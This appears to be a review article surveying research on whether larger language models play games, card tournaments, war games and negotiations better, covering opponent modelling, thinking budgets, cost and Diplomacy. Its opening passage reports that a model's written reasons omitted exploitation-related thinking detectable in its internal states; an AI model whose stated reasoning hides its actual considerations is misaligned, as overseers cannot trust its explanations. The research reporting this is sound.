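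Some of the misidentifications were understandable, because the model's input included only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a player that always defects. But in 95% of the rounds in which the model misidentified tit-for-tat, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier.

The written reasons also leave things out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique that estimates from a model's internal state which words it is close to producing. In 74% of rounds, words related to exploitation appeared among the top candidates at some point but never in the text. The technique lists 20 candidates for every token, so some of these appearances may mean little.

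*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines separately whether poker agents carry out the decisions they state and whether those decisions follow from their reasoning. It found that the link between reasoning and decision was the weaker one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar weakness inside the models, whose internal states often contained accurate information about the game that they used poorly when choosing an action. In GPT-5.4 mini, this gap between information and its use mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

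A model's stated reasons can suggest how it might have reached a move. To show that it adapted to an opponent, researchers need to change something, such as the opponent, the history of play or the reasoning itself, and see whether the move changes too.

### What it would take to credit scale

None of these studies varied model size alone. Akata and colleagues observe that larger models generally did better, but their five models came from three developers and differed in training as well as size. Lin and Hou write that opponent modelling depended on memory, not scale, but they used the same model throughout. Payne compared models from three developers, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested a single model and left the effect of size to future research. Teo did compare six sizes of Qwen in a repeated game, and contributions to the shared pot did not fall at any size.

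To attribute better play to scale, researchers would need to compare base models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Every model would have to be given the same number of past rounds, the same allowance for written reasoning, and the same instruction about whether to predict the opponent. Otherwise a larger model might do better only because it had more room for written reasoning or a longer record of past rounds.

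The opponents should follow invented patterns of play, because the training text contains a lot about tit-for-tat. The Battle of the Sexes would suit this test better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is best against any opponent that doesn't react. The opponent might be a program that chooses football twice, then ballet once, and switches to another pattern halfway through the game.

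Researchers could then replace the true history with one from a different opponent and measure how many points the model loses. A model with a good fixed strategy would lose none, while one that relies on its opponent's habits would lose many. If larger models lost more, they would be making more use of the history. Researchers should also present the same patterns as plain lists of letters, without a game, because GPT-4 could continue the alternating pattern long before it could play against it. The results would suggest that scale had helped models adapt to an opponent only if their play improved more than their performance on those lists.

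## Newly generated card games

An invented opponent keeps a model from relying on what it has read about tit-for-tat, but the game may still be familiar. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing a program that invents the games. Each is a betting game for two players with its own deck, rules and order of play. Twelve language models played 50 of these games against each other. The tournament ranked recent general-purpose models on problems whose solutions they can't have memorized, but it did not isolate the effect of model size.

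### One game in detail

The program starts from a whole number, called a seed, which determines a series of random choices. It picks the cards in the deck and the size of each hand, then arranges phases such as betting, auctions, secret simultaneous moves and peeks at the other player's cards. Some phases happen only under certain conditions, such as when a player holds a king. The program also writes the rulebook, which the models receive before play.

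Many random combinations of rules make poor games. Shadarevian and colleagues tested each game with players that moved at random, and rejected it if, for example, one seat won more than 65% of the deals that had a winner. Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed. From these, they chose 50 that were as different from each other as possible.

In the game from seed 4643, two players start with 10 chips each and put 3 in the pot. The deck has eight cards, the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts, and each player gets three. Certain hands let a player look secretly at one of the opponent's cards. In the first betting round, players can bet as much as they have. If both still have more than 3 chips afterwards, each may look at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. Each then draws another card, and they play a second round with bets of one chip.

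After the betting, if either player holds a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and their choices move one or two chips between them. If Alice holds a king, each player may swap a random card with the other. The higher-scoring hand then wins the pot. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, from 10 for a ten to 13 for a king, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

Experience of ordinary card games can mislead a player here. A king is worth only 10 points after the penalty, the same as a ten, and a pair of jacks (25) beats a pair of queens (24). The optional peek is also a bad choice, because the player risks a chip to learn something she is about to find out anyway. The players hold six of the eight cards and draw the last two right after the peek. Each player then has four cards and can work out that the opponent has the other four. A player will notice this before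 peeking only if she reads ahead and counts the cards.

A model can't have memorized a solution to a game with new rules, but it can still use general knowledge about odds and bluffing. Shadarevian and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure how well such knowledge transfers. Familiarity with poker doesn't seem to explain the models' ranking. After they controlled for complexity, games similar to two small poker variants from the research literature separated the models no more than other games did.

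### Five measures of complexity

To describe what each game demands, Shadarevian and colleagues ran simulations with simple automatic players and no language models.

| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between moves depends on later play and unseen cards |
| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison depends on who the opponent is |
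| Private information | How much a player loses by planning without regard to her own cards |
| Precision | How much a small departure from the best move costs |

Temporal contingency separated strong models from weak ones most clearly. It is the share of the variance in payoffs that comes from the next card changing how the possible moves compare. Suppose the next card is equally likely to be good or bad. A bet wins 5 chips if it is good and loses 3 if it is bad, while a check wins 3 or loses 5. The card has a large effect on the payoff, but betting is two chips better either way, so temporal contingency is 0. If a check instead wins 1 chip whatever the card is, betting is better when the card is good and checking is better when it is bad. The four possible payoffs (5, −3, 1 and 1) have a variance of 8. Half of it comes from the card's effect on the average payoff of the two moves, and half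 from the card changing how they compare, so temporal contingency is 0.5.

The name is a little misleading, because the unseen cards include the opponent's current hand. Guessing which side of a hidden coin faces up would score the maximum of 1, although it involves no planning. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a game rewards thinking many moves ahead.

### Strength in chips per game

Shadarevian and colleagues estimated each model's strength, α (alpha), from the results of its matches:

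margin = α of one model − α of the other + chance

The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so a player who wins 3 chips from the other has a margin of 6. If two models differ by 1.0 in strength, the stronger one should therefore gain half a chip per deal and the weaker one lose half a chip. The strengths of all twelve models add up to zero. Each pair of models played each deal twice, swapping seats, so neither benefited from the better position.

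Nine models played in April and May 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September and met only three to five opponents each, so their scores are less certain. The tournament had 40,412 matches in all. The software replaced unusable answers with random moves on at most 0.33% of any model's turns, so the tournament largely avoided the problem that spoiled Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first results.

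| Model | Strength, all 50 games | Strength, eight hardest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −1.07 |
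| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 |

The best and worst models are 3.3 chips apart, but most of that gap is due to Llama. The other eleven models are within 1.3 chips of each other, and the order of the top four is uncertain.

On the eight hardest games, the spread grows to 5.6 chips, or 2.7 without Llama. The wide spread is partly a result of the difficulty formula, which gave more weight to the measures that best separated the models. But the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, chosen without looking at results, gave a similar spread of 5.2 chips. Larger stakes also explain some of the increase. After adjusting for typical payoff size, the spread on the hardest games is 1.35 times the overall spread, instead of 1.7.

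The weaker models often lost through simple mistakes. The three weakest built up more than half of their deficit against the top six in deals where they held weak hands, and the mistake that lost them the most was calling a bet with a weak hand.

The ranking also held in other games. Shadarevian and colleagues used the first 50 betting games to predict each model's strength in ten more, before any model had played them. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.83 for ten card games without betting and 0.95 for six games of other kinds taken together, including a board game and a market. These results are good evidence that the tournament measured a fairly general skill.

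### Playing against an equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate a Nash equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best anyone can expect against an equilibrium strategy, averaged over both seats, is to break even. The five leading models that played against the equilibrium strategies broke even, with an average loss of 0.004 chips per deal and a margin of error of about a quarter of a chip. The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal.

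They also checked 66,306 individual decisions from the tournament, calculating how many chips each move lost compared with the best move, assuming both players followed the equilibrium afterwards. GPT-6 Astra lost nothing in 99.1% of its decisions. The leading models as a group lost nothing in 98% of decisions in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest third. The weakest group fell from 89% to 69%. However, most of the hardest games were too large to solve, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.1% comes mainly from easier ones.

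A model can break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, but loses every round to anyone who notices. The models had a mild form of this weakness. In situations where the equilibrium requires a random choice, GPT-6 Astra nearly always gave the same answer when given the same prompt ten times. In these games, an opponent who knew this could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal, assuming GPT-6 Astra otherwise followed the equilibrium.

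### Does size explain the ranking?

Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models generally did better. The advantage of newer models is clear enough, but the sizes of the leading models are not public. Where sizes are known, the ranking doesn't follow size. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, finished 2.6 chips above Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion.

Gemma also finished 0.19 chips above DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Because this gap is small and DeepSeek was slightly ahead on the eight hardest games, the two are best regarded as about equal. If total parameters determined strategic skill, DeepSeek should have finished well ahead.

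These comparisons show that a smaller model with different training can match or beat a larger one, but they don't rule out a benefit from size. Llama 3.3 is the oldest model in the tournament, and a larger Gemma with the same training might well have played better than the 31-billion-parameter one.

Results for Google's models are mixed on whether larger models play better. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 1.1 chips above Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper and probably smaller model of the same generation. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, from another line that Google sells as cheaper than Pro, equalled Gemini 3.1 Pro. Progress in training may therefore have made up for a smaller size.

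The ranking could also reflect general ability more than strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore compared it with LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.75, but the tournament predicted results in the six other games much better than LMArena did. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was first on LMArena among the eleven models they compared and sixth in the card games. This suggests that the games measure something LMArena doesn't, though it could be careful arithmetic or rule-following instead of strategy.

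### More thinking with the same parameters

Shadarevian and colleagues measured the effect of thinking budgets by having four models play the same deals against the same opponents at low and high reasoning settings.

| Model | Gain from more thinking, chips per game | 95% interval | Pairs of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 | 104 |
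| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 | 32 |

All four models improved, though this would happen by chance one time in 16. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and it was based on only three games. The benefit is plausible, but its size is quite uncertain. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured gain is about right, reducing its thinking budget would lower its performance by about as much as the gap between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

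This also makes the main ranking harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra played the tournament at a high reasoning setting and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played at its maximum, so their ranks reflect the computation used for each answer as well as anything they learned in pretraining.

### Known and unknown opponents

To study how models respond to an opponent, Shadarevian and colleagues had three language models write strategies for 20 of the games, as programs that specify what to do in every situation. Other models then played against these programs. The prompt included the opponent's program in only some matches.

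For five solved games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scored play from 0 (the worst response) to 1 (the best), though lucky cards can push a score slightly above 1.

| Player | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | – |
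| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Four of the five models exploited the program almost fully when they could see it. Gemma did about as well as the leading models, so responding to a known strategy in games of this size evidently doesn't require a very large model. Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma but did no better with the program than without it on these five games.

Without the program, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet did clearly worse. Kader and Lee found a similar difference between responding to known choices and predicting them. But some drop in score is unavoidable here, because even a perfect reasoner can't fully exploit an unknown strategy.

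Shadarevian and colleagues also examined 9,778 written explanations of moves. A language model graded each from 0 to 3 for its reasoning about the opponent, about the player's own cards and about later stages of the game. Reasoning about one's own cards was associated with higher winnings in the games where private information mattered most, as was planning ahead in the games with the highest temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent was not associated with higher winnings, even in the games with the highest opponent dependence, and this result held with three other graders.

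These matches were a limited test of whether thinking about opponents is useful. Each match was a single deal, and the models kept no memory of earlier deals and did not know whom they were playing. A model made only two or three decisions per match on average, so it saw very little of its opponent's behaviour. It could reason about what players in general might do, but it could not learn an opponent's habits over many rounds. The games also offered little reward for adapting. In the simulations, knowing which simple automatic player one faced was worth at most about 5% of the typical swing in chips.

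One small game shows how this can hurt even an excellent player. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. In equilibrium, a player with the king always bets, and a player with the jack bluffs 9 times out of 13. GPT-6 Astra correctly found this strategy, but Llama called every time it held the queen, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Although GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, its estimated strength in this game was −0.95. After a few deals, a person would probably notice that Llama never folds and stop bluffing. GPT-6 Astra couldn't adapt this way because it started every deal with no record of earlier ones.

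### When time runs out

In GENSTRAT, a model can think for a long time without giving its opponent an advantage. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when long thinking puts a model at a disadvantage. In STAR, the paper's war game, two models command equal armies on a map of hexagons and see only part of the battlefield. In one version they take turns with no time limit, while the other runs in real time, so a model's units stand idle while it thinks.

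The ratings below are a variant of Elo with extra credit for winning quickly and losing few units. The two versions had different sets of players, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Model | No time limit | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,206 | 843 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1,007 | 791 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 1,006 | 972 |
| Qwen3 14B | 973 | 1,013 |
| Qwen3 8B | 925 | 977 |
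| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 877 | 1,157 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 835 | 915 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 791 | – |

Without a time limit, increasing model size helped somewhat. Qwen3's rating rose by 82 points when its size increased from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Turning on thinking in the 8-billion-parameter model raised its rating by 134 points. The two versions of Kimi K2, which are the same size but differ in post-training, were 371 points apart.

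The ranking changed greatly under time pressure. Kimi K2 Thinking, first without a time limit, came second to last, and Qwen3 32B came last of 18. In a related comparison, Qwen3 32B took 43 actions per game, while Qwen3 30B Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, took 492. Larger models usually need more time for each token, so size can be a handicap when speed matters. Speed also depends on the hardware and software that run the model. Li and colleagues think GLM-4.6, a Chinese reasoning model, finished first in real time because it ran on a particularly fast service.

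These ratings are less precise than the table suggests. Many of the win rates in the version without a time limit are multiples of 1/13, and each model had 13 opponents, so Li and colleagues may have counted only about one result per opponent. The large gaps between thinking and non-thinking versions are convincing because they appear in several pairs of models, but the 34-point gap between Qwen3 14B and 32B could easily be luck.

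### Strength and cost

Thinking also costs money. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the strength and cost of 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models played 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, checkers, poker, bargaining and a word-guessing game. The overall rating gives each game equal weight. For six of the models, no other model was both cheaper and stronger.

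| Model | Overall rating | Cost per turn, US cents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 27.74 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 7.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 211 | 1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 119 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 0.13 |

Among these six, each improvement is expensive. Gemini 4 Carbon costs almost four times as much per turn as Gemini 4 Argon, and by the usual Elo formula it should score about 59% against Argon. Many other models cost more without playing better. Claude Opus 4.6 costs 19 times as much as GPT-6.1 Terra and has a lower rating. The best value also depends on the game. *Game Arena* (2026), an earlier study on the same platform, found a similar relation between cost and strength in chess and in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, but in poker, different models were worth their price.

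Cost depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens, so it doesn't measure model size, though it can hint at relative size within one family. In chess, GPT-6 Astra used 6,684 tokens per turn and GPT-6 Luna used 5,153, but Astra cost about 130 times as much and its rating was 986 points higher. The price difference suggests that Astra is a much larger model. If so, its size may have helped a lot, though the two models' post-training may also differ.

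More reasoning also often went with better results, but not always. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol once had nearly the same overall rating. Opus wrote about two to three times as much reasoning as Sol in checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, and won 54 of their 68 matches. In poker, Sol wrote twice as much as Opus and won 118 of 200. But Sol won all eight of their chess matches, although Opus wrote slightly more. In Dots and Boxes, Gemini 4 Carbon used more tokens than any other model, about 46,000 per turn, and came last of 39. Gemini leads in both chess and checkers, so it is unlikely to be that bad at a children's game, and its long reasoning or the test software may have caused the failure.

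The software that connects models to the games can change the results. Plomecka and colleagues updated it and retested eight of the models, and all eight ratings rose, by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, from 46 to 147. That 101-point gain is larger than the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, so even a well-controlled comparison of model sizes could give the wrong answer if the software suited one size better than another.

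## Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

Unlike in the card games, where one player's gain was the other's loss, both sides in bargaining can gain from a deal while competing over how much each gets. A good negotiator therefore needs to find a deal that is worth a lot to the two sides together and claim a large part of that value. A model could get better at one of these skills without getting better at the other.

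### Finding value and claiming it

*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game with hats, books and balls. Suppose Ann and Bob must divide one book, two hats and two balls. Ann gets 4 points for each ball, 1 for each hat and none for the book. Bob gets 6 points for the book and 1 for each hat or ball. Neither knows the other's values, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

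| Ann gets | Bob gets | Ann's points | Bob's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls, both hats | Book | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Both balls, one hat | Book, one hat | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Both balls | Book, both hats | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| One ball, one hat | Book, one ball, one hat | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| One ball | Book, one ball, both hats | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Splitting the hats and balls evenly, as in the fourth row, wastes 3 points even though it looks fair, because Bob holds a ball that Ann values far more. Once Ann has the balls and Bob has the book, they have only the hats left to bargain over. Bob can still do better for himself by keeping a ball. In the last row, he gets one more point than in the 8–8 deal, and Ann gets four fewer.

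*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiations adapted from business-school courses, defines a party's surplus as what the deal is worth to her minus what she would get by walking away. The joint surplus is the sum of both parties' surpluses, and a party's share is her surplus divided by that sum. If Ann had another offer worth 4 points, the 9–7 deal would give her a surplus of 5 and Bob a surplus of 7, so her share would be 42%.

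Haggling over a price mostly tests how well each side can claim a share of the joint surplus, since the surplus is the same at any price they agree on. A score based only on the joint surplus tests only the ability to find value.

### Stronger models create more and take more

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on unequal opponents, with more than 5,000 games played by over 30 models. The models played three types of game, in which they divided items, bargained over a treaty, or decided together which projects to fund. More capable models raised the joint surplus but also took more from weaker opponents. Zhang and colleagues report that play shifts from fair to exploitative within the capability range of today's leading models.

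These two effects can leave the weaker side worse off even when the two sides' combined score rises. Suppose Ann's agent improves and moves the outcome from the fourth row of the table to the first. The combined score rises from 13 to 16, but Bob's score drops from 8 to 6.

Calling a deal exploitative requires a standard of fairness. For the first two games, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis with the same title, uses the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two surpluses. In the example, this is the 8–8 split, whose product is 64, compared with 63 for 9–7 and 60 for 10–6. For the funding game, the thesis uses a rule under which people pay for a shared project according to how much they benefit from it.

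The pattern depends on the game. In the thesis, exploitation was clearest in item division and the treaty game, while failures to coordinate were more of a problem in the funding game. The conference paper, however, describes the treaty game as the most robust to gaps in capability, so it is unclear how well treaties protect a weaker party. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports an exception at high levels of competition, where results no longer moved steadily in one direction as capability rose.

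Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar result in a small market where Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, but both groups gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings.

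### A rating is not a size

Zhang and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. A model can rank higher because it is larger, because its developer chose better training text, or because post-training made its answers more useful or more pleasant to read. The models come from many developers and generations, so all of these vary at once, and their curve doesn't show what happens when only parameters and training text grow.

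The forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring* raises the possibility that the votes behind the rating reward persuasiveness more than intelligence. If so, highly rated models might get better deals because they are more persuasive, even if they are no better at working out what the other side wants.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of size more directly by having six Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. Larger models generally got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1.

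This is fairly good evidence that size helps a model win a larger share of a deal's value. It provides little evidence about whether size helps a model find terms that benefit both sides, because the two sides bargained only over price. All six models had gone through instruction tuning, and some of the larger models' advantage could come from following instructions more reliably. Weak agents in these experiments sometimes broke their budgets or sold below cost.

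The link between size and performance is much less regular across developers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a link among Gemini models but no consistent one across all the models it tested. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) likewise found that size did not reliably predict results across five games. Even if size helps within a family, it may be a poor guide to which of two unrelated models will negotiate better.

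At least some smaller models seem to struggle to find valuable trades. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that, in a trading game with coloured chips, two smaller models from Google and OpenAI created much less surplus than people or GPT-4o did. About 90% of the smaller models' offers were one-for-one swaps. They rarely proposed a losing trade, but rarely proposed one that would gain them much either.

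### Differences between developers

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measured both skills in a supply-chain game. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over the number of units and the total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. If demand is high, an order of 80 units creates an expected profit of about $2,160 for them to divide. An order of 60 units, a natural guess for a seller who doesn't know the demand, would create only about $1,795.

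Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When models played copies of themselves, the companies' flagship models reached 98.9% of the best possible joint profit, the middle tier 96.4% and an older tier 91.0%. The older tier accepted deals that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, and the flagships never did.

The experiment's design accounted for only 7% of the total variation in joint profit, and capability explained about two-thirds of that 7%.

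To compare how well models claim value, Liang and Xu had each of several pairs play in both roles.

| Pair | Buyer's share when the first model sells | Buyer's share when the second sells | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 52.3% | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 61.2% | 79.0% | 17.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 54.3% | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 66.4% | 7.3 |

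GPT-5.2 did better than the weaker OpenAI model, as expected. But choosing between two companies' flagships mattered about as much as choosing between the stronger and weaker OpenAI models. "Flagship" is only a company's label, so Gemini 3 Pro may simply be more capable than the other two flagships. Differences in capability are a less convincing explanation for Qwen3-Max's results. It got the worst terms of the three as a seller, even though it found slightly more joint profit than GPT-5.2 when each played itself.

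Some of the difference seems to come from habit rather than capability. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the profit, while GPT-5.2 buyers took 37.9% in the same game. The two copies are equally capable, so the uneven split must come from how the model plays each role. Another model can profit from a seller that concedes easily without reasoning any more deeply.

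Liang and Xu also compared three Qwen3 models. Joint profit rose from 94.1% of the maximum with 14 billion parameters to 96.1% with 32 billion and 98.7% for Qwen3-Max. The share of loss-making deals fell from 5.4% to 1.7% and then to zero. Alibaba hasn't disclosed the size of Qwen3-Max, and all three models are post-trained, but the improvement fits the idea that larger models are better at finding value and avoiding bad deals.

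### Why thinking helped in some negotiations

Zhang and colleagues found that larger thinking budgets did not reliably improve bargaining. Hakimov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested models with reasoning on and off in English, German and Italian. The models played the item-dividing game, a game in which players moved objects on separate grids until the grids matched, and a game in which players agreed on which items to keep in a sinking balloon.

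Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5's average score from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100. Hakimov and colleagues call this a 31.4% improvement in their abstract, but it is a gain of 31.4 points, or about 50%. They also write in the abstract that cost rose by nearly 400%, which would make reasoning nearly five times as expensive, but in their analysis they give the figure as almost four times.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the scores measure. In Hakimov and colleagues' games, two copies of the same model played each other, and the score depended on how good the outcome was for the pair. In the competitive version of the item game, a deal lost marks only if one player could have gained without hurting the other. Every 16-point deal in Ann and Bob's table is therefore perfect, and so is the 4–9 deal, because Ann can't get more unless Bob gives something up. The balloon game penalized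 lopsided results. If one player got 90% of her best possible result and the other got 30%, the pair scored 45%, less than if both had got 60%. A model that used its reasoning to take more from its partner would not have raised the pair's score, and might even have lowered it.

The games also left a lot of room for improvement. The balloon game had 15 or 35 items with different weights and values, so extra computation could help a model find a good combination. The scores counted rule-following too, and in the item game a single formatting mistake could end play. In the English version of that game, GPT-5 scored 32.3 without reasoning and 87.9 with it, while Claude 4 rose only from 90.1 to 94.4.

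Reasoning training did not always improve results, though. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters averaged 35.7, while a version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs averaged 15.1.

In the supply-chain game, by contrast, more reasoning could add little profit. GPT-5.2 reached 97.2% of the best joint profit at its low reasoning setting and 97.7% at its high one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liang and Xu compared amounts of reasoning, while Hakimov and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with none, and some reasoning may help more than adding further reasoning does. More reasoning did bring agreement sooner, after an average of 2.53 rounds instead of 2.95. But both sides got the same increase in reasoning, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model that reasons longer gets a larger share of the profit when bargaining with one that doesn't.

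Zhu, Cui and colleagues' results also suggest that extra help matters most where a model is doing badly. They added steps for tracking the other side's preferences and planning each round. In a job negotiation between two copies of the same model, these steps raised the share of the maximum joint surplus achieved from 75.4% to 86.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96.0% to 97.0% for GPT-5. Pairs of business students averaged 87.4%.

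Reasoning probably helps most when a model would otherwise miss good deals or break the rules, and it may help much less with claiming a share of the surplus. This could explain why the results differ, but the studies also used different models and games, as did the card-game tests in which more thinking seemed to help. A direct test would let only one side reason, swap the roles, and report both the joint surplus and each side's share.

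Long reasoning can even prevent a model from making a deal. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers bargained over prices before a matching procedure paired them. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found a partner only 2.5% of the time, because its answers ran into a 90-second limit on the researchers' single-GPU computer.

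Faster language models struggled there too. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested nine, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, against the two strongest purpose-built negotiating programs. Each model played both shipper and carrier. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of the 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters came closest to beating the programs. It earned the highest average profit of any shipper, but its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

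## General models against purpose-built players in Diplomacy, Stratego, Pokémon and poker

Purpose-built programs outplay language models in many games, as they did in the freight market. Most of them are much smaller than a leading language model, so their strength must come from something other than size. The usual explanations are training through self-play, search during play, and a separate component that estimates what the opponent is hiding. The importance of each varies by game.

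### How Cicero chose its words

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 of them to win. Each turn, the players talk privately and then submit written orders for their armies and fleets. All orders take effect at once. Players need allies to make progress, but promises are not binding.

Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022 by choosing moves separately from writing messages.

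Cicero first used a network trained on games between people to predict every power's orders from the board and the conversation so far. If England had promised to help, the network would rate English help as more likely. Used alone, such a network is easily misled by false promises, because players in the training games often made the moves they had promised.

A planning algorithm then corrected the predictions by asking what each power stood to gain. It gave each possible set of orders a probability proportional to

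h × exp(Q / λ)

where h is the probability that a human player would choose those orders, Q is their expected value given what the others are likely to do, and λ (lambda) sets how closely the prediction sticks to human habits. Suppose people in England's position betray France 10% of the time, betrayal is worth 0.2 more than loyalty, and λ is 0.1. The weight on betrayal is multiplied by e², or 7.4, and its probability rises from 10% to 45%. The algorithm repeated this for all the powers until the predictions settled, and Cicero chose orders that did well against them.

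The language model wrote to England only after Cicero had planned its orders. It received those orders, along with the orders that Cicero predicted England would give or was trying to get from it, and wrote messages to fit them. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have hurt Cicero's position. When England replied, Cicero predicted and planned again.

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of Cicero's language model as 2.7 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of GPT-3, which was two years older. The paper also cites a 2024 analysis which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication. Cicero's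 success therefore came mostly from its planner, which was not produced by next-token training.

Cicero still depended on human data. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so a program can learn one without human data. Diplomacy has no such guarantee. A program that has only played copies of itself may learn customs that people don't share, and then nobody will ally with it. The term h in the formula kept Cicero's predictions close to how people play.

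### General models at the same board

Duffy and colleagues tested whether language models could play Diplomacy without special training. They wrote software that describes the board in text, lists every legal order, and identifies the enemy units and unclaimed centres nearest to each of the model's units. With this help, models with 24 billion parameters could finish games.

Duffy and colleagues compared 13 models by having each play France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score added up the years a model survived and the centres it held, with a bonus for an early win. Larger models generally scored higher and the 24-billion-parameter models scored lowest, though many of the margins of error overlapped. Duffy and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning grows with model size and emerges from large-scale language modelling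 without specialized training.

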